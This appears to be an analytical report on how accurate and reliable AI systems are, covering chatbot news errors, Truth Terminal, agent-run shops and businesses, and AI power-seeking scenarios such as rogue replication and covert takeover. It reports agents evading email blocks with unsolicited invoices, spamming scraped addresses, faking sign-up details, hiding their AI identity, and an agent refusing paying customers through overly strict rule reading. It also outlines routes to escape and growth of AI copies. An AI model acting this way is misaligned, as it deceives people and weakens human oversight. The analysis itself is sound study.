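Tests from 2026 gave more favourable results, though none repeated the EBU's method. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot spotted this falsehood. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines,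 but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

The British charity Full Fact found more errors on newer and less prominent claims. When its staff asked about fake images and false stories then circulating online, several models repeated misinformation, in some cases even after Full Fact had published a correction (Full Fact, 2026). In a separate test, staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and none repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum. But the models sometimes gave old figures as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

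Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, writes that chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so make a conspiracy theory seem more respectable. A simple count of errors would miss this weakness.

On this evidence, chatbots are right about the news more often than they are wrong, and they have probably improved, but they make errors that would worry a newspaper editor. Their errors also spread differently from a person's, because a popular chatbot that gets a new law wrong may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks. One error could then reach as many people as a national broadcaster's would.

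### Whether people forgive machines

If people abandoned a machine after its first mistake, a chatbot would need to be very accurate to keep its influence. Experiments from before chatbots suggested that people do something close to this. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) asked people to predict how well business students would do, or how American states would rank by number of airline passengers. A statistical model was given the same task and the same information.

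In most of the five studies, some participants first saw the model's forecasts and how wrong each one was. Others saw a person's forecasts, both sets or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. The model was the better choice, since human errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in forecasts about students and nearly twice as large in forecasts about airlines. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, and in most of the studies this was true even of those who had seen it outperform the human.

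In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had seen the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. Confidence in human forecasts differed less, from 2.70 among people who had seen no forecasts to 2.47 among those who had seen their own, and that difference could be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake.

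Later research suggests this is less of a general rule. In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, participants could invest with human or algorithmic fund managers, and about as many favoured the algorithms as avoided them. People who had low expectations of algorithms gave more weight to the algorithms' errors.

Two reviews from 2025 combine hundreds of results and report them as Cohen's *d*, a difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) covered 76,142 participants over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21), which had shrunk to almost nothing in the most recent studies, especially in judgements of competence. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) drew on 163 studies and found that people preferred AI (*d*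 = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than a human at the task and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred the human (*d* = −0.50). Both reviews mostly concern attitudes to AI in general, and provide less evidence about what happens after a visible mistake.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants did best to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

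| Failures seen in ten attempts | Value of one use at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

The middle column assumes that the tool would succeed as often as it had in the demonstration. Its value then falls by 44 per cent between the top and bottom rows, but the bids fell by only 22 per cent. People underrated a fairly reliable tool and bid nearly the full value of one that failed half the time. Some of the bids may have been low because people doubted their own ability to write the instructions. Errors on easy diagrams hurt the tool's standing no more than errors on hard ones, although Anthis and colleagues had expected them to hurt it more.

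An error can reduce trust only if the user notices it. Dietvorst and Anthis showed their participants every mistake, but a person who asks a chatbot about a foreign election usually isn't told whether the answer is right. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, classified users' reactions to errors they knew about. About 9 per cent of reactions to factual errors expressed a complete or lasting loss of trust, compared with 18 per cent of reactions to hallucinations (things the chatbot had made up).

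These numbers allow a rough estimate of how long an inaccurate chatbot could keep its audience. Suppose each user asks five news questions a week and one answer in five contains a major error, as in the EBU study. Each user then gets one major error a week, and if they notice one in ten, they notice one every ten weeks. If 9 per cent of users leave after each error they notice, about half will remain after seven noticed errors, or 70 weeks. If users noticed every error, about half would be gone in seven weeks. People often say they have lost trust in something but keep using it, so the audience might last longer than this.

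### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a bot that became famous, and rich on paper, without giving anyone reliable information. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher in New Zealand, created it in 2024. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he made it by further training Llama, a freely available model from Meta, on conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus.

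*An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025), a BBC article, gives the fullest account but warns that many of the details are hard to confirm and come from Ayrey himself. The bot began posting on X on 17 June 2024. It wrote obscene jokes, claimed at various times to be a forest, a god and Ayrey, and promoted a mock religion based on a notorious shock image from the early internet. By October 2025 it had nearly 250,000 followers.

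In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen talked with the bot on X. It posted that it needed money for hardware, technical support and a "stipend" for Ayrey. Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin, which he later called a grant with no conditions. Ayrey says Andreessen first contacted him privately to check that the bot was autonomous.

Then, on 10 October, an anonymous account replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to a new "memecoin", a cryptocurrency based on a joke. The coin, Goatseus Maximus or $GOAT, was named after the mock religion. People who own a memecoin often give large amounts of it to a public figure, hoping that the person will promote it and raise the price. Owners of $GOAT did this with Truth Terminal. Ayrey asked the model several times whether it endorsed the coin. It did in essentially every version of its answer, and he approved a post saying so.

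| | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on X | Read its feed and wrote possible posts | Ayrey chose among them and approved what went out |
| Andreessen's $50,000 | Asked for money and supplied a wallet address | Andreessen decided to give, after contacting Ayrey |
| $GOAT | Wrote the jokes behind it and an endorsement | A stranger created it, Ayrey approved the endorsement, and traders bought it and gave it away |
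| The money | Posted wishes about how to use it | Ayrey and his team secured the wallet and planned a non-profit to own it |

Ayrey says he picks the post that best represents what the model intends, and steers it away only from something truly harmful, such as inciting a riot. He could still have refused at every stage. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* therefore calls the bot semi-autonomous. Fabian Stelzer, an AI researcher whom Walker interviewed, compares its followers to an audience that wants to suspend disbelief.

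The holdings were worth nearly $500,000 when The Daily Dot wrote a sceptical early account. About a month after the coin appeared, all the $GOAT in existence had a market value of more than $1 billion. Walker values the bot's wallet at its peak, in early 2025, at about $50 million in one passage and more than $66 million in another. These were paper values, because selling a large share of a memecoin would have pushed its price down.

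The coin's total value later fell by more than 90 per cent, settling at around $80 million, so traders who bought near the top lost nearly all the money they put in. Walker gives no later figure for the wallet. In October 2024 hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote a different coin. The wallets were safe, and Ayrey says his team then moved the bot's assets to a more secure one. In 2025 he set up the Truth Collective, a planned non-profit that is meant to own the wallets and the bot's intellectual property until the law allows AI systems to own property.

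Truth Terminal's followers came for its absurd claims, so these did not hurt it the way errors hurt a trader. It also had many chances to succeed. It often posted dozens of times a day, so it had probably published a few thousand posts before the coin appeared. Most of them brought in no money, but a bad joke did little harm, and it needed only one wealthy donor and one popular coin.

Survivorship bias makes Truth Terminal's story a poor guide to the chances of similar bots, since there seems to be no reliable count of those that gained nothing. Truth Terminal also had advantages most imitators would lack. It was a novelty, its creator had a talent for publicity, and a famous investor noticed it within weeks.

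### Whose influence it is

A system can change what millions of people believe without gaining power it can use for its own ends. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments changed opinions substantially, but the researchers chose which side each model argued, and the same model would argue the opposite in another conversation. Any political gain would have gone to whoever gave the instructions. Chatbots' mistakes about the news also change beliefs, but unrelated errors, such as an outdated figure on one subject and an invented quotation on another, don't serve a consistent goal.

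For influence to give an AI system power of its own, the influence would have to advance an aim that the system keeps from one conversation to the next. People would also have to act on their new beliefs in ways that gave the system money, access or protection, and the company that runs it would have to be unable or unwilling to take these away. A company that dislikes what its chatbot tells people can rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) or withdraw the model.

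Truth Terminal met the second of these conditions better than ordinary chatbots do, since strangers sent it money. But people managed the wallet that held the money, and nothing in Walker's account suggests that the bot could have spent any of it against Ayrey's wishes.

Ayrey's plans could change that. He asks the bot what it wants and tries to act on its answers, and he says the goal is for it to "own itself". If the non-profit's trustees had to follow the bot's instructions, the bot would have real control over money, and people would have given it that control without requiring it to be accurate about anything.

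## AI agents given money and told to make a profit

Truth Terminal received its money as gifts. Since 2025, companies have also given AI agents money and told them to increase it by selling things to the public. These trials are the most direct tests so far of whether AI systems can accumulate resources. Running a shop is harder than trading in one respect, because a shopkeeper may find no buyers at any price, while a trader can nearly always sell at the market price.

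### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its office. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, set up the equipment and software. Anthropic described running such a shop as a good preliminary test of an AI system's ability to manage and acquire economic resources.

The agent could research suppliers, answer requests, set prices and manage stock, but its mistakes and the discounts customers got from it kept it from making a profit in the first phase, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the company's other vending agents had made a meaningful profit either, although staff regularly stepped in to help. In one case, a customer who wanted nothing in stock asked to buy credit for later. The agent agreed to sell it at the "happy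 hour" price, which amounted to borrowing money on very bad terms. The customer had also asked it to put a trust score and a business score in every message, and it seemed to prioritize those scores over profit.

In the second phase, Claudius reported to another AI agent, Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. The shop eventually became profitable, though Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* mentions that this may simply be because customers had grown tired of pressing for deals. The shop also got a newer model, new instructions and better tools at the same time, so nobody can tell which change helped most.

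In June 2026 a co-founder of Andon Labs claimed that people could hardly run the shop better. That may be true, but an office shop is an easy business in one way. Its customers walk past it every day, so it doesn't have to advertise.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and pays $2 a day for the site. The run ends if the agent misses that payment for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

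In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the rankings with an average of $15,515 over five runs, 31 times its starting money. Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, about four times the top score.

Andon Labs reports a margin of error of about $1,100 on Astra's average. That margin would be much larger if even one of the five runs had gone bankrupt, so the best models can keep a simulated business going through thousands of steps without a fatal error.

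However, the simulation supplies the customers. Sales depend on the price, season, weather and day of the week, so a machine with sensible goods at sensible prices always finds buyers. The agent's main problem is to buy cheaply, and Andon Labs says the best models do this well. Models may also notice that they are in a simulation and behave differently, as ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* discusses. Real-world tests avoid this problem, but nobody can repeat them under the same conditions.

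### The San Francisco shop

In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the shop's name, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compares Luna's role to a chief executive's.

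After about four months, just under $62,000 of the money remained, according to the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, cited in Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. The shop had sold about 800 products for about $25,000 in total, which was less than the roughly $26,000 spent on running the AI, even before stock, wages and rent. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a local reporter's visit in September, when the shop had no customers.

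The agent had plenty of help from staff, who ignored its plan to leave goods unlabelled and have customers phone it for prices. They labelled the goods with prices the agent set, including $48 for a book whose own label said $25. The agent also failed to get a permit for the awning and shop sign. One employee thought a human manager would have got one long before.

In August the agent dismissed a worker for the first time, though people did much of the work, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). The agent had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It warned the employee and arranged training but took no further action. Andon Labs eventually told the agent to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. The agent then recommended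 dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs, which formally employs all the staff, says it does not want anyone's livelihood to depend on an AI's judgement alone.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, managed the café through a messaging app, and human baristas made the coffee. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the first two weeks positively.

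*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports, citing the Associated Press, that by 12 May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000. Much of the spending was on setup. The agent had arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An Andon Labs employee blamed the limit on how much text the model could process at once. When old orders dropped out of that text, the agent could no longer take them into account.

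Over two months the agent paid suppliers about $15,000 and took in about $9,000 in sales. At about $4,500 a month, sales had slowed since the opening weeks, when curiosity probably brought people in. Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with one of OpenAI's GPT models, according to ZenML, but the café still made no profit. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café earned.

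### The Make Me a Million benchmark

One bad location or one unlucky idea could explain the losses at the shop and the café. Andon Labs' next test spread that risk over 15 businesses and let the models choose what to sell. The test ran for 77 hours from 30 November 2026, and Andon Labs published the results on 5 December. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules.

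Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Every business had an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could launch other agents to help them. They could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers, and they had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

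All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists each one's sales and loss. The amount a model's businesses spent equals their revenue plus their losses.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |
| Total spending | $447 | $1,711 | $1,410 |
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
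| Smallest loss | $18 | $95 | $130 |
| Largest loss | $254 | $503 | $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It also read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away people who were ready to pay, in one case even though an actor to play Santa was available in time. Andon Labs says Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), adds that Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data.

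The pessimism was justified, at least for those 77 hours. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all 15 businesses, just as penny bets would have beaten the models' average results in KellyBench. But a gambler can compare its forecasts with the odds before betting, while a new business usually has to spend some money to find out whether anyone will buy. Because Astra hardly tried, it lost little money but also learned little about whether anyone would buy.

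Claude Fable 5.2 came closer to having a business. It earned $316 from four sales of reports that builders need to show that a house meets the energy code, and $338 from two sales of same-day funeral programmes. Its other five sales earned about $44 in total. The funeral business made the largest loss of the 15, because it spent about $840 to earn its $338.

All 12 sales in the test came through Google's advertisements. About 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on one of Claude's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for businesses run by people. At 4 per cent, the same clicks would have brought Claude about 26 sales and, at the same average price, about $1,640. Claude would still have lost about $70, even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil. To make a profit, it needed either to turn more of its clicks into sales than the typical human seller does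 or to pay less for each click. The comparison is a little unfair to Claude, because many of the human sellers presumably have established names and customer reviews.

Gemini 4 Neon asked for the least help and finished last. It completed tasks that the other two passed to a person, and it readily promised customers things it did not have. It twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form, which Claude refused to do. Astra asked for human help 21 times, although the agents were supposed to manage without it.

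The published losses leave out the cost of running the models. Andon Labs concludes that the best models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. It has an interest in that conclusion because the businesses ran on Pion, its platform for AI-run companies, which it began opening to other users in September. Its results support the claim that models cannot yet do this better than the claim that they are getting close, because nobody had run the same test on earlier models to measure progress. Five businesses per model over three days in the Christmas season are also too few to rank the models reliably. For example, excluding Claude's worst business would reduce its average loss from $203 to $128.

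### Bottleneck Labs' tests

Another company, Bottleneck Labs, gave its agents more freedom. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, one agent was given a computer, $350 and an existing iPhone app with 61 users, and told to grow the business as much as possible in 24 hours. It improved the app's code but could not get past the checks that keep automated programs off sites such as Reddit. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. It also spent $99.50 on 50 professional testers to increase the number of users, and set up the job so that they had an incentive to buy the product. The business ended with 66 users and no new revenue.

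One of the agent's more successful moves was to ask a person for help. It emailed the founder of a patients' forum, who gave it permission to advertise the app there. When a check for bots stopped it from posting, it asked the founder to post for it, and he agreed.

Bottleneck Labs ran a larger test, described in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). It gave seven agents $300 each, an unrestricted computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing except $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. The agents' bank balances fell by $360 in total, and running the models cost about $2,800.

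Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, offered paid checks of other people's software. It emailed the owners free reports until its email provider stopped it, then paid for a second email service, which also blocked it. The payment company Stripe emails customers when a business invoices them, so the model used it to send 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, to strangers who had not ordered anything. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was a legitimate way to sell. When people complained, Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices.

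Grok chose to sell rewritten CVs. It collected hundreds of email addresses from people looking for work on the forum Hacker News, and one of these people complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. After reaching its own email limit, Grok also sent unsolicited invoices for $81. Most of the other agents paused themselves until a later hour and spent the majority of their time that way. One of them, Muse, paused for more than 40 hours in a row.

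The seven businesses had only 11 genuine visitors between them and made no sales. If each visitor had had a 4 per cent chance of buying, there would still have been a 64 per cent chance of no sales at all. The lack of sales is therefore better evidence that the agents could not reach customers than that customers disliked the products.

### Which failures greater accuracy would fix

Agents fail in these businesses for several reasons, and only some of them have much to do with accuracy. An agent could therefore become much more accurate at each task and still lose money.

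Better memory, or simply better notes, would prevent many errors caused by forgetting, and the agents in Vending-Bench 2 have tools for keeping notes. The café's agent would not have bought so many gloves if it had known what was already in the cupboard, and the shop's agent would have enforced its attendance policy if it had remembered it. But the savings would probably be modest. The café would have had to cut its payments to suppliers by 40 per cent just to match its sales, and it would still have had to pay for staff, premises and the model.

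Gullibility looks like inaccuracy but is harder to remove. The agent that sold credit at the happy hour price understood the customer's request but misjudged whether to agree. AI companies train their models to be helpful, and helpful assistants tend to say yes. This error is a bias rather than a random slip, so asking the model again may not help, and customers who discover it will exploit it repeatedly. According to Slashdot, *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded a vending agent that Andon Labs had helped set up to give away its entire stock. A stricter supervisor and clear sales targets seem to have reduced the problem at Anthropic's office shop.

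Poor demand was the biggest problem for the shop, the café and the 15 online businesses. An agent can order candles without making a mistake and still fail to sell them. It lacks a better idea than its competitors have of what people will pay for, or a cheaper way to reach them. Forecasting demand more accurately would help with this, but better bookkeeping would not. Some barriers are also unrelated to judgement, because websites try to block automated visitors however good the agent's products are.

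Greater accuracy could even make an agent more passive. If most new businesses lose money over three days, an agent that knows this and has only three days should do very little. Muse's 40-hour pause is a different problem, because it saved some computing costs but used up most of the time Muse had to earn anything. Clearer instructions or a limit on pauses might prevent this.

More accurate agents would still be dishonest, and their dishonesty might become more profitable. Qwen's plan to send invoices through Stripe was technically competent and got round the email limits. Its invoices averaged $247, so a single payment would have made it the highest earner of the seven. The agent in San Francisco also showed some judgement when it chose not to tell certain job candidates that it was an AI. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, it withheld this when it thought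 the truth would make them less likely to accept.

So far the dishonest methods have mainly led to complaints, blocked accounts and runs ending early. Qwen had sent all 50 invoices before its run ended. An agent that sent fewer, more believable invoices might have lasted longer.

### How long people take to make a profit

Human founders would also have poor results after 77 hours. Many would still be filling in forms, whereas the agents had websites, payment systems and advertisements running within days. New shops and cafés often lose money for their first year or longer, and start-ups with wealthy investors can lose money for much longer. Amazon, founded in 1994, made its first quarterly profit at the end of 2001, although it is an example drawn from the companies that survived.

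A loss in the first months is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't run a business. Sales growth and the profit on each sale are better evidence. Amazon's sales grew enormously during its years of losses. The café's sales fell after the first weeks, and on many days they did not cover the cost of the software that managed the café. In San Francisco, the model cost about $33 for every product sold, and the average product sold for about $31. A larger shop could spread that cost over more customers, and the price of running a given model tends to fall, so the model's cost per sale may well shrink.

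The fairest comparison would be with people given $1,000, the same rules and the same 77 hours. They would have some advantages, such as friends to sell to and no trouble passing bot checks, but they could not run five businesses at once without sleep.

### Many cheap attempts

A platform such as Pion lets an operator start businesses in bulk and make a profit even if most of them fail. Venture capital funds work in much the same way, with far larger sums. The 15 businesses in the Make Me a Million benchmark lost an average of $183 each, and Bottleneck Labs' agents each used about $400 of computing in a similar time. At those rates, a failed attempt costs about $580 and a hundred attempts would cost about $58,000. A single business worth more than that would cover the cost of them all.

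The tests are too small to show whether one attempt in a hundred would succeed. All 22 new businesses failed, 15 from Andon Labs and seven from Bottleneck Labs. But even if each attempt independently had a 10% chance of making a profit, all 22 would fail about 10% of the time.

The attempts would not be independent, though. A hundred copies of one model would probably have many of the same ideas and would bid against one another for the same advertising space. They would also depend on the same few companies to carry their advertisements and process their payments, and any of these companies could close all the accounts in a day. In all of these tests, the money also belonged to a company that could replace the model, cancel its invoices or switch it off, and both Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs used that control.

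## What the cases mean for scenarios of AI power-seeking

Bottleneck Labs ended Qwen's run when people complained about its invoices. People could stop a power-seeking AI system in the same way. How reliable the system must be depends on how it tries to gain power, because a mistake that loses a shopkeeper a day's sales could ruin a conspiracy.

### One decisive secret bid

In one scenario, a system hides its aims until it can take control in a single move, before anyone can react. This scenario leaves the least room for error, because one failure that people notice may end the plan. Coup plotters face a similar risk and succeed about half the time once they act, but they need to take over only one government. An AI system seeking irreversible power would have to overcome every government that might resist.

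The system could still make many mistakes that nobody saw, such as drafting a hundred bad plans and discarding them. It could also wait, as patient plotters do. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term aims might behave well long after its release because an open bid for power was not yet worth the risk. It would most need secrecy and a good sense of its chances of success.

Current agents seem to be weak at both. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it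 running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. The agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check, but they did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what opponents would do.

The assessment is limited because the companies could withdraw from it silently and because METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months. Later tests suggest stealth is improving more slowly than other skills, since GPT-6 Astra was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking simulated networks but hardly better at avoiding detection.

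### Gradual gain through business and persuasion

A system could instead earn money and win an audience legally. Most errors do little harm here, as is true for traders, founders and pundits. Carlsmith also thinks that a system could gain much of its power peacefully, for example by selling useful goods and services.

The main difficulty is that accumulating wealth takes time. Suppose a system starts with $1 million and doubles it every year. It needs 20 years to reach $1 trillion, which would still be a small part of the world's wealth. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that people discover what it is doing and take the money, it has a 12 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, that chance rises to 82 per cent. The system can therefore get many business decisions wrong, but it must almost never reveal that it is keeping the money for its own purposes.

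Banks can freeze accounts and courts can seize property, so the system would eventually have to stop them. It would then face many of the problems of a secret bid, though with far more resources. For now, agents struggle with the first stage. None of the 22 new businesses that Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs tested made a profit.

### Many copies acting independently

An AI system might also copy itself onto computers that its developers don't control, obtain more computers and copy itself again. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), which considered future systems, found no decisive barrier to a large population of such copies. METR thought the copies could pay for computers with money from fraud, and that the authorities would struggle to shut them all down.

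Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, work out how often each copy of an AI would have to succeed at adding more copies for the population to grow. In their model, each copy makes one attempt per interval and succeeds with probability *q*. A success adds *κ* copies on average, and a share *μ* of the existing copies disappears each interval, for instance because people shut them down. The population then changes at a rate of *κq* − *μ* per interval, so it grows if *q* is greater than *μ*/*κ*.

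Suppose each success adds one copy and 5 per cent of copies disappear in each interval. Copies that fail 92 times in 100 would still double in number about every 23 intervals. A population that started with one copy would die out through early bad luck about 60 per cent of the time, but one that started with ten would die out less than 1 per cent of the time.

This route tolerates many individual errors but few shared ones. If defenders double the rate of loss to 10 per cent, the same population shrinks. If they find a weakness that all the copies share, they may be able to remove most of them at once. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the proportion of copies lost does not depend on how many there are, although a large population would probably attract more attention. They also assume that computing power does not run short, and they call their model a toy.

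Their main result is that if copies work together and a larger group is better at breaking into computers, there can be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect. A population of ten agents might then die out in a test, even though a thousand of the same agents would multiply. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and measure how the group's abilities change.

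METR's finding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments makes its 2024 analysis less hypothetical, though a small deployment is far from a large population. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, suggests limits on spending, resources and the number of agents. It places rogue replication at the edge of what such organisations can address. Even a large population surviving on scattered computers would have only a modest kind of power, and would still need some way to control anything else.

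### Handing decisions to AI systems

People might also give AI systems power one decision at a time because the systems are useful, without any AI system seeking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part in culture. If cheaper AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve those interests. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies can more easily ignore its citizens.

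This scenario tolerates the most error, because an AI system only has to be a better bargain than the person it replaces. Suppose a clerk handles insurance claims for £10 each and gets 3 per cent of them wrong, while an AI system handles them for £1 each and gets 5 per cent wrong. If an error costs the insurer £100, the clerk costs £13 per claim and the AI system costs £6. The insurer saves money by using the AI system, even though it makes more mistakes. There is no plot for those mistakes to expose, and the remaining staff will correct some of them.

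Reliability still affects how much people hand over to AI. An insurer won't automate a decision if one error could ruin the company. Andon Labs, for instance, kept the final decision on dismissing its shop worker. A company that loses money through automation can also hire people again. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will eventually lose the ability to turn back, because companies that automate more will outcompete the others and then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. For that to happen, AI systems would have to do most important work well, which is a much higher standard than processing claims requires, though they could reach it one task at a time.

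### People seizing power with AI's help

A person or small group could also use AI systems to seize power. This isn't power-seeking by AI, because the systems might do exactly as they were told. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people then use. Or a small group could have sole access to systems far more capable than anyone else's.

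AI systems helping people seize power could be less reliable than AI systems acting alone, because the people would supply the aim, the official authority and much of the judgement, and could correct mistakes. Replacing accomplices with software would also leave fewer people who might reveal the plan. But if the software failed in front of undecided officers, it could hurt the attempt as much as the acting president's shaking hands hurt the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow.

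### Carlsmith's estimate with less reliable systems

Carlsmith gave each of his six steps a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The last column of this table illustrates how the total would change if AI systems made more serious mistakes than he expected.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 | Illustration with less reliable systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful planning systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
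| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 40% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 20% |
| 6. This destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 95% |
| All six | about 5% | about 2% |

Competence matters most in steps 1, 4 and 5. In step 1, a system must outperform the best people at some tasks that confer power, but it may be poor at others. Lower reliability makes step 4 less likely because early failures give people time to respond, and step 5 less likely because seeking power is much easier than getting it. Carlsmith notes that $1 trillion in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the disempowerment of humanity.

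Lower reliability therefore reduces the estimate, but makes it negligible only if one of the steps becomes almost impossible. The estimates are for 2070, so the mistakes of today's agents matter only if later systems still make them. Someone who now considered the first two steps certain would get a total of about 10 per cent from the other four, and halving step 5 would bring that back to about 5 per cent. These figures are all rough, and Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate varied between about 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

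### The limits of long-range planning

Barak and Edelman give a reason to doubt step 5 even for very capable systems. Beyond some point, nobody can predict complicated events much better than a simple rule can. Advanced weather models are very useful for days or weeks ahead, but they lose their advantage over simple rules at longer range. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where results depend on large numbers of people reacting to one another. An AI might therefore be a far better engineer than a human, but would have a much smaller advantage, if any, as a chief executive.

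They add that people opposing a power-seeking system would have their own AI tools for short tasks such as securing software, so the system would need an advantage over the people and their tools combined.

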